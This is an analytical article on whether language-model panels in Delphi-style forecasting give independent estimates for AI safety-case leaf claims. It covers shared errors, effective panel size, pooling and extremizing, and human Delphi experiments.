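# Does the Delphi method's independence assumption hold when the panellists are language models?

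## What the Delphi method promises and what a safety case asks of it

The Delphi method combines the judgements of several experts into one estimate. The experts answer the same questions separately and anonymously, then revise their answers after an organiser sends each a summary of the group's answers. After a few rounds, the organiser takes the median or mean as the group's answer. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method for military forecasting in the late 1940s and early 1950s. Since the 1980s it has been used most in medicine, according to Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023) in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*.

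Some researchers have begun to use large language models in place of human experts, in some cases to estimate how likely it is that particular claims about an AI system's safety are true. People combine experts' answers because they expect the experts to be at least partly independent, so that one expert's answer may correct another's mistake. This expectation is less obviously true of language models, because they have learned from much the same text and a single organiser often writes all their instructions.

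### Safety cases, leaf nodes and defeaters

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and it later spread to car making, healthcare and high-rise building safety, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety frameworks, but Feakins, Habli and Morgan doubt that the AI versions yet qualify as safety cases. In the older industries, engineers build the case from the start of development and maintain it until they retire the system, whereas the AI literature mostly describes arguments, made at deployment, that testing has found nothing bad.

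The argument is structured as a tree. The top node is a broad claim, for example that deploying a certain model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. It branches into narrower claims that together imply it, and the branching stops at claims that evidence can support directly, which are called leaf nodes.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, work through a small example with invented details. A developer claims that it needs at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its model offline. Three narrower claims support this. The first is that monitoring detects every new attack within one day, the second concerns how fast the developer revises its safety case in response, and the third is that the model goes offline within one day of the top-level safety claim becoming false. The argument also needs a side-claim that these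 steps follow each other without delay, because otherwise all three could be true and the seven days could still run out. (This is a branch that Feakins and colleagues criticise in the template the example comes from, where the claim of "no risk" from novel attacks rested straight on evidence with no argument in between. The expanded version at least supplies an argument to attack.)

The evidence for the claim about going offline within a day is a successful test of the emergency protocol. A defeater is a stated doubt that, if it stands, undermines a claim, its evidence or the step between them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) says that defeaters "record what can undo a claim". In this example, the defeater is that staff may not follow the protocol under pressure, in which case a test in calm conditions is a poor guide to a real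 emergency.

Barrett and colleagues sort defeaters by what they attack. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim itself is false. For the shutdown claim, that might be a record of the same developer leaving a dangerous system running for a week. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as half the test log being missing. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, the test succeeded, but it took place at night with no paying customers connected.

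For each leaf, an assessor wants the probability that the claim is true given its evidence, written P(C|E) and called leaf-node confidence. If the claim is that a model scored no higher than a set baseline on a test, and the evidence is the reviewed test result, then the claim follows from the evidence and P(C|E) is 1. The shutdown claim is harder. A rehearsal can show that engineers are able to switch the model off, but someone has to forecast whether executives would give the order when doing so would cost them a great deal of money.

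The forecast also has to be very good. Barrett and colleagues took a fragment of a safety case with seven components, all of which had to hold, and found that one must be 99.3% sure of each component to be 95% sure of the whole, since 0.993⁷ is about 0.95. Being 95% sure of each component would give only about 70% confidence in the whole. A full safety case has many more than seven components.

Many safety engineers distrust putting numbers on confidence. Of 19 practitioners in an interview study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 viewed it negatively and one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby, who devised the method of calculation that Barrett's team used, advise against reading much into the absolute figure at the top of the argument. They recommend using the method to compare arguments or to decide where more work is worthwhile. Errors in the probabilities matter somewhat less for these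 uses, but a comparison still goes wrong if the people or machines supplying the leaf probabilities overrate one sort of claim more than another.

### The classical procedure

Barrett's team used the Delphi method for these forecasts, with fifty simulated experts that all ran on one language model. The method was originally designed for people. Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, gave its purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus of a group of experts". In their experiment, carried out about ten years before publication and summarised in Brown's *Delphi Process* (1968), seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount. They answered five questionnaires about a week apart. The highest estimate was about 100 times the lowest on the first questionnaire and about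 three times the lowest on the last.

*Analysis of the Future* (Helmer, 1967) describes the rounds one by one, using the example of a panel asked in what year a machine will be able to understand standard IQ tests and score above 150.

1. Each panellist answers alone. In Helmer's panel the latest answer was 2100.
2. The organiser sends everybody the median and the interquartile range, meaning the interval that holds the middle half of the answers, and invites them to revise. Anyone whose new answer falls outside that range must give a reason.
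3. The organiser sends round the new figures with a short summary of the reasons for extreme answers. Panellists revise again, and those still outside the range explain why the opposing arguments did not persuade them.
4. The organiser circulates these criticisms, everyone answers for the last time, and the median of the last answers becomes the answer of the group.

The final median was 1990, with an interquartile range from 1985 to 2000. Over the rounds, the median had moved much earlier and the range had narrowed considerably, which Helmer presumed was because some of the arguments were convincing. The panel had agreed fairly closely on a date that was decades too early. No machine could do anything of the kind even in 2000.

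Each step is there to deal with a known fault of committees, as Dalkey (1969) sets out in *The Delphi Method*. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant individuals, because the person who talks most in a meeting sways the group, and talking correlates very little with knowing. Controlled feedback keeps out what Dalkey calls noise, the large part of any discussion that serves the members' interests and does not help solve the problem. Taking a median at the end removes the need for a unanimous verdict, and with it some of the pressure to conform. Panellists revise their answers in private because people dislike abandoning an opinion they have voiced in public. The exchange of reasons is instead meant to bring up considerations that, as Brown explains, an expert may have overlooked or dismissed too quickly.

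The worst case of these faults is what psychologists call groupthink, the tendency of a close-knit group to put agreement ahead of critical examination. Members keep their doubts to themselves and then take each other's silence for assent. Khodyakov and colleagues say anonymity helps reduce both groupthink and the halo effect, where a good general impression of a person influences how others receive what they say.

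Anonymity does not remove the pressure entirely, because a panellist who sees the median still knows where the majority is. Helmer noticed that having to justify an extreme answer made panellists "without strong convictions" drift towards the middle, while those who thought they had a good argument stayed put. This works well if the panellists with stronger convictions also know more. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, warn that feedback consisting only of statistics may even encourage the group pressure that Delphi was meant to prevent, and they recommend circulating the panellists' reasons as well. Delphi's overall record with people is still fairly good. Rowe and Wright count twelve studies in which Delphi panels beat the plain average of people who never interacted, two in which they did worse, and two ties.

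### Three senses of "independent"

When somebody calls a panel independent, they may have any of these in mind:

- **Separate answering.** Each panellist answers without seeing the others' answers.
- **Distinct information.** The panellists hold different relevant evidence or knowledge. On the shutdown claim, one might know how the emergency protocol works, another what the developer's contracts with customers say about outages, and a third how boards have behaved in past crises.
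- **Error independence.** Knowing one panellist's error tells you nothing about another's. If one of them overrates the chance of a prompt shutdown, the next is no more likely to overrate it than before.

Panellists can answer separately without having different information or making unrelated errors. Three experts who answer in separate rooms but formed their views from the same company policy document have much the same information and will probably be wrong in the same direction. Experts with different information can also make related errors. A protocol engineer and a contracts lawyer know different things, but both may tend to assume that organisations do what their rules say. Two people with identical evidence can still make unrelated mistakes in reasoning from it, and averaging their answers would partly cancel those mistakes.

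A formula that Barrett and colleagues give for weighing evidence shows what a second opinion has to be like to be worth having. They use it for two pieces of evidence, E₁ and E₂, bearing on a claim C:

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The left side is the factor by which the second piece of evidence raises or lowers confidence in the claim. Let E₁ and E₂ be the answers of two panellists. If the first answer lets you predict the second whether or not the claim is true, then both probabilities on the right are close to 1. Their ratio is also close to 1, so the second answer barely changes confidence in the claim. The second answer supports the claim only to the extent that it would have been surprising if the claim were false.

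Of the three properties, the Delphi procedure itself guarantees only separate answering, and only in round one, when panellists give what Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, calls "separate and private answers" to prepared questions. From the second round on, every answer may depend on all the earlier ones, because the organiser sends panellists a summary for them to take into account. Dalkey names three things that could then make answers converge: social pressure, further thought about the problem, and information passing between panellists. The organiser hopes for the third, but any of them could produce the same narrower range at the end, so agreement in the last round cannot count as several separate confirmations of the answer.

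The organiser has to rely on recruitment to get panellists with distinct information and independent errors. Rowe and Wright sensibly advise choosing between five and twenty experts of varied backgrounds, whose combined knowledge covers the whole problem. The questionnaires cannot make up for a panel whose members all know the same things. Dalkey warned in the 1969 memorandum that a group has at least as much misinformation as any one of its members, as well as at least as much relevant information, and that a given procedure may well pool the misinformation.

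Dalkey's own panellists, mostly students from the University of California, Los Angeles, did not have unrelated errors either. If their guesses at almanac facts had scattered at random around the truth, the group's error would have been much smaller than Dalkey measured. The panellists had some error in common, and taking the median cannot remove that part. Error independence was therefore never fully true of people, and the question for language models is how far they fall short of it and whether they fall further short than a human panel would.

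### When the panellists are language models

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how text continues, and it answers questions by continuing the text it is given. In a panel of language models, each panellist is a call to a model. The base model is the language model that produces a panellist's answers, whatever role the panellist plays. The prompt is the text the organiser gives the model, including the question, any evidence and the instructions. A persona is an expert role that the prompt assigns, such as an economist or a policy analyst. Temperature is a setting that controls how randomly the model chooses each word, so the same model can give different answers to the same prompt.

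An organiser can easily get language models to answer separately, probably more easily than people, who may know each other and talk. The organiser leaves the other panellists' answers out of each first-round call, and the model has no other way to see them.

Whether the panellists have distinct information is more doubtful. Fifty calls to one base model draw on the same training text, so panellists given the same evidence in their prompts all have the same information. A higher temperature varies their answers without adding information. A persona might help more if it leads the model to use knowledge it would otherwise leave out. A panel of models from several companies might also help more, although these models were trained on many of the same documents.

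Barrett and colleagues count the reproducibility of their panel's estimates as an advantage. Dalkey also valued reproducibility, but he meant that a second analyst using the same approach with different experts would get similar results. Running the same model again is a weaker check, because an error from the training data will recur every time. A shutdown estimate that stays near 90% over ten runs could still be wrong.

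When every panellist is a language model, one of the three kinds of independence, separate answering, can still hold for one round. Whether the other two hold depends on how much the models' knowledge and errors overlap, and on how much overlap a panel can have before adding members stops improving the estimate.

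## Theory: what pooling can correct when panellists share errors

Averaging a panel's answers reduces the errors that differ between panellists but not the errors they share. How much a larger panel helps therefore depends on what proportion of the error is shared, which simple algebra can quantify.

### The error of an average

Suppose a perfect assessor who read the evidence would give a 70% probability to the shutdown claim (that a developer will take its model offline within a day). A panellist who answers 85% is 15 percentage points too high. Part of that may be shared error, which is common to the whole panel, perhaps because everyone has read the same reassuring company policies. The rest is the panellist's individual error, which is unrelated to anyone else's.

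Suppose that, over many questions, the shared error has a standard deviation of s and each panellist's individual error has a standard deviation of w. (The standard deviation is the typical size of errors that scatter around zero, and its square is the variance.) The variances of unrelated quantities add up, so a single panellist's total error has variance σ² = s² + w². Averaging n answers leaves the shared error unchanged, because it is the same in every answer. The individual errors partly cancel, so the variance of their average is w²/n.

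The error correlation ρ is the fraction of a panellist's error variance that the whole panel shares, s²/σ². Putting ρσ² for s² and (1 − ρ)σ² for w² gives

error variance of the average = σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]

If ρ is 0, this variance is σ²/n, so adding panellists can make the panel as accurate as desired. But when ρ is above 0, the variance never falls below ρσ², however large the panel.

Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, derive the same formula by expanding the square of the average error, which contains n variances and n(n − 1) covariances. They also prove that when some panellists are better than others, or some pairs have more in common than others, the formula still gives the average result over all possible groups of a given size. In that case, σ² is the average variance and ρ is the average covariance divided by σ².

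Their data come from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected economists' quarterly forecasts since 1968. They estimate ρ at about 0.80 for forecasts of economic growth one quarter ahead, and at about 0.58 for inflation. Averaging five growth forecasts instead of using one cuts the mean squared error by 16%, and averaging fifteen cuts it by 18.5%. For inflation the cuts are 34% and 39%. Diebold and his co-authors attribute the difference to the greater variety of the inflation forecasts, because simple models of growth are hard to beat, whereas forecasting inflation requires a wider range of models. For both variables, averaging five to ten forecasts gives most of the benefit.

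The benefit runs out so early because the (n + 1)th panellist lowers the variance by only σ²(1 − ρ)/[n(n + 1)]. The second panellist removes half of the variance that averaging can remove, and the eleventh removes less than one hundredth of it.

More sophisticated ways of combining the answers do not remove the shared error. When all panellists are equally accurate and every pair has the same error correlation, the plain average is the best weighted average, as Diebold and colleagues show. The median, which Delphi organisers usually prefer, does not remove the shared error either, because adding the same amount to every answer shifts the median by that amount.

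Another way to put the result is to ask how many panellists with uncorrelated errors would do as well as the actual panel. Setting σ²/m equal to the variance above and solving for m gives the effective panel size:

effective panel size = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As n grows, this approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ.

| Error correlation ρ | 5 panellists | 10 panellists | 50 panellists | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
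| 0 | 5 | 10 | 50 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.96 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.24 | 1.25 |

The idea goes back to *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985), which called the upper limits on precision "remarkably low". *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have?* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) concludes that an extra correlated expert usually adds very little. At a correlation of only 0.1, fifty panellists are worth fewer than nine independent ones, as the second row of the table shows. The limit may be even lower for language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) puts it at about 2.6 independent panellists for a panel drawn from seven model families.

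### Fifty calls to one model

Fifty calls to a language model with the same prompt are independent draws from one distribution, since no information carries over from one call to the next and each answer is sampled afresh. Averaging the answers reduces the random variation between calls, but it doesn't correct an error in the distribution's mean. If that mean is 82% for the shutdown claim and the right answer is 70%, the average approaches 82% as calls are added, and so remains about 12 points too high.

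The fifty answers are independent given the model's mean, so someone who already knows that mean learns nothing about the second answer from seeing the first. But nobody using the panel knows how far the mean lies from the truth. Every answer shares that error, which makes the answers strongly dependent as estimates of the truth, and asking the model again can't reveal how large the error is.

Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, report a result by Wallsten and Diederich about people who are in this position. If every judge has the same underlying probability in mind and the judges differ only by random variation, more judges do not make the average any more diagnostic of the truth. (That is slightly too strong for a small panel, where averaging does remove some noise. Once the noise is gone there is nothing further to gain.)

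As an illustration with invented figures, suppose an organiser calls one model fifty times about each leaf. The model's mean answer is typically 12 points from the truth, and single answers scatter around that mean by about 6 points. The error variance of one answer is 12² + 6² = 180, so its typical error is 13.4 points. The correlation between the errors of any two answers is 144/180 = 0.8, which gives an effective panel size of 1.24. The average of all fifty answers has a typical error of √(144 + 36/50), or about 12.0 points.

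The organiser will find this error hard to notice because only the spread of 6 points is visible. The usual formula for the standard error of an average, the spread divided by the square root of n, gives 6/√50 = 0.85 points. This correctly estimates how close the average lies to the model's own mean, but it is too small by a factor of 14 as an estimate of how close the average lies to the truth. Running the whole panel again would make the result look even more accurate, because the second average would typically land within about a point of the first. An assessor who took this reproducibility for accuracy would report 82%, give or take a point or two, when the figure should be 70%.

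### What diversity contributes

Many people who favour diverse panels appeal to an identity that the social scientist Scott Page, in *Leveraging Diversity*, calls the diversity prediction theorem. Write θ for the truth, sᵢ for the answer of panellist i and c for the average of the answers. Then

(c − θ)² = average of (sᵢ − θ)² − average of (sᵢ − c)²

The squared error of the group equals the average squared error of its members minus their diversity, where diversity is the average squared distance of the answers from the group's average. This identity follows from algebra and holds for any set of numbers. Page illustrates it with Francis Galton's data on visitors to a country fair who guessed the weight of a steer. The average squared error was 2,956.0 and the diversity was 2,955.4, so the group's squared error was 0.6. A typical guess was off by about 54 pounds, while the average of all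 the guesses was off by less than one pound.

Because diversity cannot be negative, the squared error of the average answer can never exceed the members' average squared error. *The Robustness of the Diversity Prediction Theorem I* (2023), a blog post on the mathematics, extends this guarantee to many other measures of error. Its practical lesson is that averaging can be expected to do at least as well as picking one member's answer at random. That is a fairly low bar, and an organiser who can tell which panellist is best may do better by using that panellist's answer alone.

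An organiser can't rely on greater diversity alone to make a panel's average more accurate. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) shows this with an example of two forecasters and a true value of 0.5. Their diversity rises from 0.04 to 0.14, but the squared error of their average also rises, from 0.0025 to about 0.106. In the identity, diversity and the members' average error both depend on the same answers, so a change that increases diversity will normally change the average error too. Page has made the same point, in a passage the critique quotes, that choosing the most diverse group regardless of accuracy makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals regardless of diversity.

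Raising a model's temperature can make a panel look more independent without making it more accurate. In the invented example, the members' average squared error is 180 and the diversity is about 35, which leaves a squared error of 145 for the group. Suppose that a higher temperature doubles the individual error from 6 points to 12 and leaves the model's mean unchanged. The average squared error rises to 288 and the diversity to about 141, so the group's squared error is now 147, slightly worse than before. Yet the error correlation falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and the effective panel size rises from 1.24 to 1.96, only because the individual members have become less accurate. Effective panel size compares a panel with one of its own members, so it is a poor guide for choosing between two panels unless their members are about equally accurate.

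Pooling can reduce shared error if a change makes that error differ between panellists. Suppose the organiser divides the fifty calls as evenly as possible among four models of equal quality. Of each model's 12-point error, suppose 8 points are common to all four, for example because they all learned from the same optimistic documents, and 8.9 points are specific to the model. (These combine by squares, so 8² + 8.9² is about 12².) Averaging over the four models leaves the common variance of 64 unchanged but reduces the specific variance from 80 to about 20. The individual variance of 36 falls to 0.7 as before. The panel's error is therefore √(64 + 20 + 0.7), or about 9.2 points.

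Most of this gain comes from using more models, and very little from making more calls. One call to each of the four models would give an error of about 9.6 points, compared with 12.0 for fifty calls to a single model. One call to each of two models would give about 11.0. But no number of equally good models could bring the error below 8 points while the common part remains.

Mixing models also exposes some of the hidden error, since the answers now spread by nearly 10 points instead of 6. If the organiser averaged within each model first and treated the four averages as four data points, the standard error would be about 4.6 points. That is much closer to the true figure than 0.85, but still only half of it, because an error that all the models share doesn't make their answers differ.

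The assumption of equal quality matters. If one model had a specific error of only 4 points and the other three had 8.9, an equal average would be as accurate as the best model on its own, leaving aside the small individual errors. With a larger gap, including the three weaker models would make the forecast worse than the best model's. An organiser can avoid that only by knowing which model is best at this sort of question, which is usually hard to find out for forecasts about safety.

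A model by Broomell and Budescu helps explain why different sources share errors. In it, each expert's opinion is a weighted average of cues (pieces of evidence such as medical test results) plus random noise. Two opinions become more similar when the experts give the cues similar weights or when the cues themselves tend to agree. Even if one expert considers only the first cue and another only the second, their opinions correlate as strongly as the cues do, less an allowance for noise. Broomell and Budescu found that the correlation between cues matters most. For a safety claim, two models might draw on different company documents and still agree because the same public relations department wrote both.

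(Their correlations concern opinions and not errors, and the two should not be mixed up. Two excellent experts will have highly correlated opinions simply because both track the truth. Only the correlation that remains after subtracting the truth belongs in the formula for effective panel size.)

*Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy* (Hong, Page and Riolo, 2012) offers a more hopeful model. Its simulated forecasters predict whether an outcome will be good or bad from a few of its attributes. Forecasters who consider the same attributes make perfectly correlated predictions. Those who consider entirely different attributes make negatively correlated predictions, whose errors cancel even better than those of uncorrelated ones. The paper compares a reward for being right with a market-like reward that is larger when fewer others are right, and forecasters who learn alone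 with forecasters who can copy a more successful neighbour. The market-like reward and isolated learning together produced the most accurate groups and the least accurate individuals. Developers of language models mostly do the reverse. They reward each model for being right on its own, and they are free to borrow methods that worked for a competitor. If the simulation is any guide, this should make individual panellists strong but their panels rather weak.

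### When to push a pooled probability outward

The calculation so far treats a probability like any other quantity, such as the weight of a steer. But when several people with different evidence all lean the same way, the right pooled probability can be more extreme than any of their answers.

Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, the shutdown claim is as likely to be true as false. A protocol engineer has evidence that is four times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and so answers 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. A contracts lawyer has a different piece of evidence of the same strength and also answers 80%. If the two pieces are unrelated once we know whether the claim is true, somebody who had both would multiply the two ratios and reach odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. The average of the two answers is still 80%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) write that weighted averaging "does not behave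 as if it collects information from the forecasters". They discuss extremizing as a remedy, which moves the pooled probability closer to 0 or 1.

Now suppose the engineer and the lawyer both got their 80% from the same policy document. There is only one piece of evidence, so the right pooled answer is 80%. Multiplying their odds would count the document twice. With fifty calls to one model that has read one document, multiplying the 4 to 1 odds would count it fifty times and wrongly give near certainty.

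A common method is to take the geometric mean of the panellists' odds and raise it to some power. In the example, the correct power is 2 when the panellists have different evidence and 1 when they have the same evidence. When their evidence partly overlaps, the power depends on how much. It equals the effective panel size given earlier if the panellists start from even odds, each draws the correct conclusion from their own evidence, and the noise in that evidence is normally distributed with the same correlation ρ between every pair. For fifty panellists with ρ = 0.8, a pooled answer of 80% should then rise to only about 85%. For repeated calls with the same prompt, the power should stay at 1 because random variation in a model's wording adds no evidence.

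Organisers tend to choose the power that would have worked best on past questions. The forum post *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* is sceptical of this because the power is a free parameter, and a value that suited one set of questions may not suit the next. A value that suited human forecasters of geopolitics, who read different newspapers and know different countries, would be especially unsuitable for a panel of identical models.

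Distinct information does not always justify moving the pooled forecast further from 50%, either. Suppose the claim in the example instead starts with a probability of 90%, because most developers have kept similar promises, and the engineer and the lawyer each find something discouraging and come down to 80%. Each piece of evidence alone lowers the odds from 9:1 to 4:1, and both together lower them to about 1.8:1, or 64%. The pooled answer should be closer to 50% than either individual answer because the evidence moves the panel away from its shared starting probability, which need not be 50%. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) is part of the literature on when to make a pooled forecast less extreme.

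One reason to correct an average outward, away from 50%, does not depend on panellists having distinct information. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* that the probability scale is compressed at its ends, so random error pulls an average towards 50%. If a model's underlying probability for a leaf is 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, and random variation multiplies or divides those odds by seven equally often, half the calls give 99.9% and half give 93.4%. Their average is 96.6%, which is below 99% because the high answers had almost no room to go higher. A drop of this size matters a great deal for leaves in a safety case, which often need to be above 99%.

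The median avoids this effect, and an average of log odds arguably does too, so an organiser can use one of those instead of pushing the average outward afterwards. Either approach only recovers the 99% that the model would have reported without the noise, and that figure may itself be wrong.

### From one leaf to the whole argument

An assessor who has a probability for every leaf still has to combine them into a confidence for the claim at the top. Barrett and colleagues use two rules from Bloomfield and Rushby's method, both for arguments in which every component must hold. The product rule multiplies the probabilities together and assumes that the components are independent. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts, where the doubt about a component is 1 minus its probability, and takes the sum away from 1:

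product rule: P(top) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

sum of doubts: P(top) ≥ 1 − [(1 − p₁) + (1 − p₂) + … + (1 − pₖ)]

The fragment about detection and shutdown has seven components: three leaf claims, a side-claim for each leaf that its evidence can be trusted, and a side-claim that the steps follow each other without delay. Barrett's team first tried illustrative values between 60% and 90%. The product rule gave an overall confidence of 17%. The doubts added up to 150%, so the sum-of-doubts rule gave a negative number, which the team rounded up to 0. To reach 95% overall, each component needs about 99.3% confidence (99.27% under the product rule and 99.29% under the sum of doubts). The two rules nearly agree at such high levels because the chance of two components failing together is tiny.

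In deriving the second rule, Barrett and his co-authors mistakenly say that the doubts add up exactly when they are independent, and they later list independence among the rule's assumptions. The doubts add up exactly when they are mutually exclusive, meaning that no two components can fail at once. If two claims each carry a 10% doubt, the chance that at least one fails is 20% when the failures are mutually exclusive, 19% when they are independent, and 10% when they always occur together. The sum is never too small, so the rule is a valid lower bound whatever the dependence between the claims. An assessor can therefore apply it without defending an assumption of independence, which makes it more useful than Barrett and his co-authors suggest.

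The claims in the fragment are not independent. Barrett's team observe that the same budget, people and research may support monitoring, revision of the safety case and shutdown, so a funding cut could undermine all three. This dependence tends to raise the chance that every claim holds, because when failures cluster, it is more likely that nothing fails. With seven components at 99.3% each, the product rule gives 95.2%. If all seven always stood or fell together, the figure would be 99.3%. In the worst case, where no two could fail together, it would be 95.1%. For an argument of this shape, dependence between the claims can therefore put the true confidence at most 0.1 percentage points below the product.

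(The opposite is true where either of two arguments would be enough to support a claim. Two such arguments with a 10% chance of failure each will both fail 1% of the time if they are independent, and up to 10% of the time if they are not. Barrett and colleagues suggest adding diverse supporting arguments as a way to raise confidence, and the gain depends on the arguments failing for different reasons.)

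The last two paragraphs take the seven probabilities as correct, but the panel that supplied them may be biased in the same direction on every leaf. Unlike dependence between claims, which comes from the developer and its systems, this bias comes from the panel and would exist even if the claims were unrelated.

Suppose the panel reports 99.3% for each of seven components when each should be 98.3%. The stated confidence for the whole is 0.993⁷ = 0.952, but it should be 0.983⁷ = 0.887, so overstating each component by one point overstates the whole by 6.5 points. If the errors were still typically one point but independent across components, some would be too high and others too low, and together they would typically shift the result by only about 2.5 points. The total error grows roughly in proportion to the number of components when they share the same error, but only with the square root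 of that number when the errors are independent.

The sum-of-doubts rule does not protect against this. From the seven reported figures, it would give a lower bound of 95.1%, whereas the correct probabilities give 88.1%. The rule allows for any dependence between the claims, but it requires their probabilities to be correct.

One point is also a small error compared with the earlier example, where the panel's average missed by 12. Errors in percentage points are usually smaller near 100%, where there is less room for them on one side. But a 99.3% leaf allows only 0.7 points of doubt, so an estimator has to be accurate to within a fraction of a point before the calculation at the top of the tree is worth doing.

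The correlation between panellists' errors does not fully capture a shared bias of this kind, because it is usually calculated by subtracting each panellist's average error and comparing what remains. If two models both rate every claim one point too high, that point is subtracted from each, and their errors might even appear uncorrelated. An expression on Page's slides separates bias from correlation by adding the squared average bias to the variance and covariance terms. Anyone testing a panel for use in a safety case needs to measure both how far the panellists' errors move together from question to question and how far the panel as a whole sits above or below the truth.

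Safety engineers have run into the same problem with human assessors. Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna (2025), in *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument*, started from a real case in which test equipment was found, after the safety case was issued, to have been out of calibration. This cast doubt on every test that had used the equipment. The tests were spread across many branches of the argument tree, and nothing in the tree linked them. They propose labelling each piece of evidence with the person who produced it, the person who approved it and the equipment involved. A program can then lower the confidence in everything that carries a given label and recalculate the confidence at the top of the tree.

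They tried this on an example safety case for a train control system, with 58 claims and 42 pieces of evidence. The program flagged that one approver, called Jane Green in the example, had passed a 29-page report in under three hours. She had also approved almost all the other verification reports. Casting doubt on her approvals cut confidence in the top claim by 67.68%.

A base model that estimates every leaf is in Jane Green's position, and the same labelling would work for it. If each leaf probability were labelled with the model that produced it, an assessor could lower all of that model's estimates by one percentage point and recalculate the overall probability. For an argument with 42 components that all had to hold, each rated just high enough for 95% overall, this would lower the overall probability to about 62%.

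## Experiments and field records with human panels

Human panellists also share errors, so it would be unfair to expect full independence from language models. Researchers have tested human panels on questions with known answers and measured how strongly experts' errors correlate.

### Dalkey's experiments at RAND

In 1968 Dalkey and his colleagues put some 350 questions to panels of 11 to 30 paid students and collected about 13,000 answers. They took the questions from almanacs because the students would not know the answers but could make an informed guess. One question was how many telephones Africa had in 1965. Between rounds the students saw the median and interquartile range of their group's previous answers.

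In the main comparison, the median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51, and stayed the same on 80. Feedback therefore helped in 64% of the cases where it changed the median. Each of the eleven groups improved on at least as many questions as it got worse on, although the improvements were mostly small.

To check whether the students had improved simply by thinking again, Dalkey asked two groups to answer a second time without feedback, one after half an hour and the other after a day. Their medians improved on 13 questions and worsened on 16, which suggests that the gains in the main experiment came from seeing other people's answers.

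Students who kept their first answer (Dalkey calls them holdouts) tended to be more accurate than those who changed it. This can improve the group's answer even if nobody learns a new fact. Suppose the truth is 100, and half the panel answers 90 while the other half answers 40. If the first half keeps its answer and the second half moves to the group average of 65, the average rises to 77.5. The method depends on the holdouts being closer to the truth, and would make the answer worse if they were confidently wrong.

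Feedback also made the answers look more accurate than they were. In the first round, the group's error was larger, on average, on questions where the answers were more spread out. After feedback the answers were much closer together, but the error had not shrunk in proportion, so a given spread now went with a larger error. Dalkey concluded that the answers had converged too much. An organiser who treats the narrow final range as a margin of error will be overconfident.

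The students may have known they were less certain than their answers implied. In two experiments, Dalkey asked for a low, middle and high estimate instead of a single number. Adding up these private ranges gave a distribution about three times as wide as the spread of the single answers, wide enough to account for the groups' surprisingly large errors. This is a good reason to ask panellists for ranges, although doing so does not bring the median closer to the truth.

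Asking students how much they know is less useful for identifying the best panellists. The correlation between students' confidence and accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.65 across groups, and the students who rated themselves highest were no more accurate than the whole group. A group's average confidence on a question did help predict the size of its error.

Two of the experiments compared Delphi with face-to-face discussion. In the first, ten graduate students worked in two groups of five, and the questionnaire median beat the discussion group's consensus on 13 of 20 questions. Chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in eight. Dalkey also cites a stronger result by Campbell, whose panels forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi was more accurate on 13, and groups that chose their own method were more accurate on two.

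### Thirty years of comparisons

Rowe and Wright collected the later experiments in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999). Delphi beat plain averaging in twelve studies and lost in two. It beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that it beats other structured group methods.

Rowe and Wright's 2001 chapter shows that the twelve favourable studies are weaker evidence when examined individually. Only five found a significant gain in accuracy over the rounds, and two of those may have used the same data. Another five favoured Delphi but were inconclusive. The last two found a benefit only under certain conditions. In one of these, by Jolson and Rossow, computing company staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions from their own field and less accurate on others.

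The other conditional result, by Parenté and colleagues, is more worrying for safety cases. Their panels improved at predicting when an event would happen but not whether it would, which is the sort of question an assessor asks when seeking leaf-node confidence.

In one of the two unfavourable studies, by Gustafson and colleagues, the final Delphi answer was worse than the panel's first-round average on seven of eight items. In one of the two ties, Sniezek had given all the panellists the same information, and Rowe and Wright comment that this left Delphi with no basis for improving on an average.

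Most of these experiments used students and almanac questions, and many fed back only a mean or median with no reasons. Rowe and Wright consider this a poor test of Delphi and think a proper one, with experts who exchange arguments, might do better. That is plausible, but the evidence on whether exchanging arguments helps is mixed. Dalkey found no benefit from circulating reasons. In a later experiment by Rowe and Wright, people who received reasons changed their forecasts less than people who received averages, but their changes tended to be improvements.

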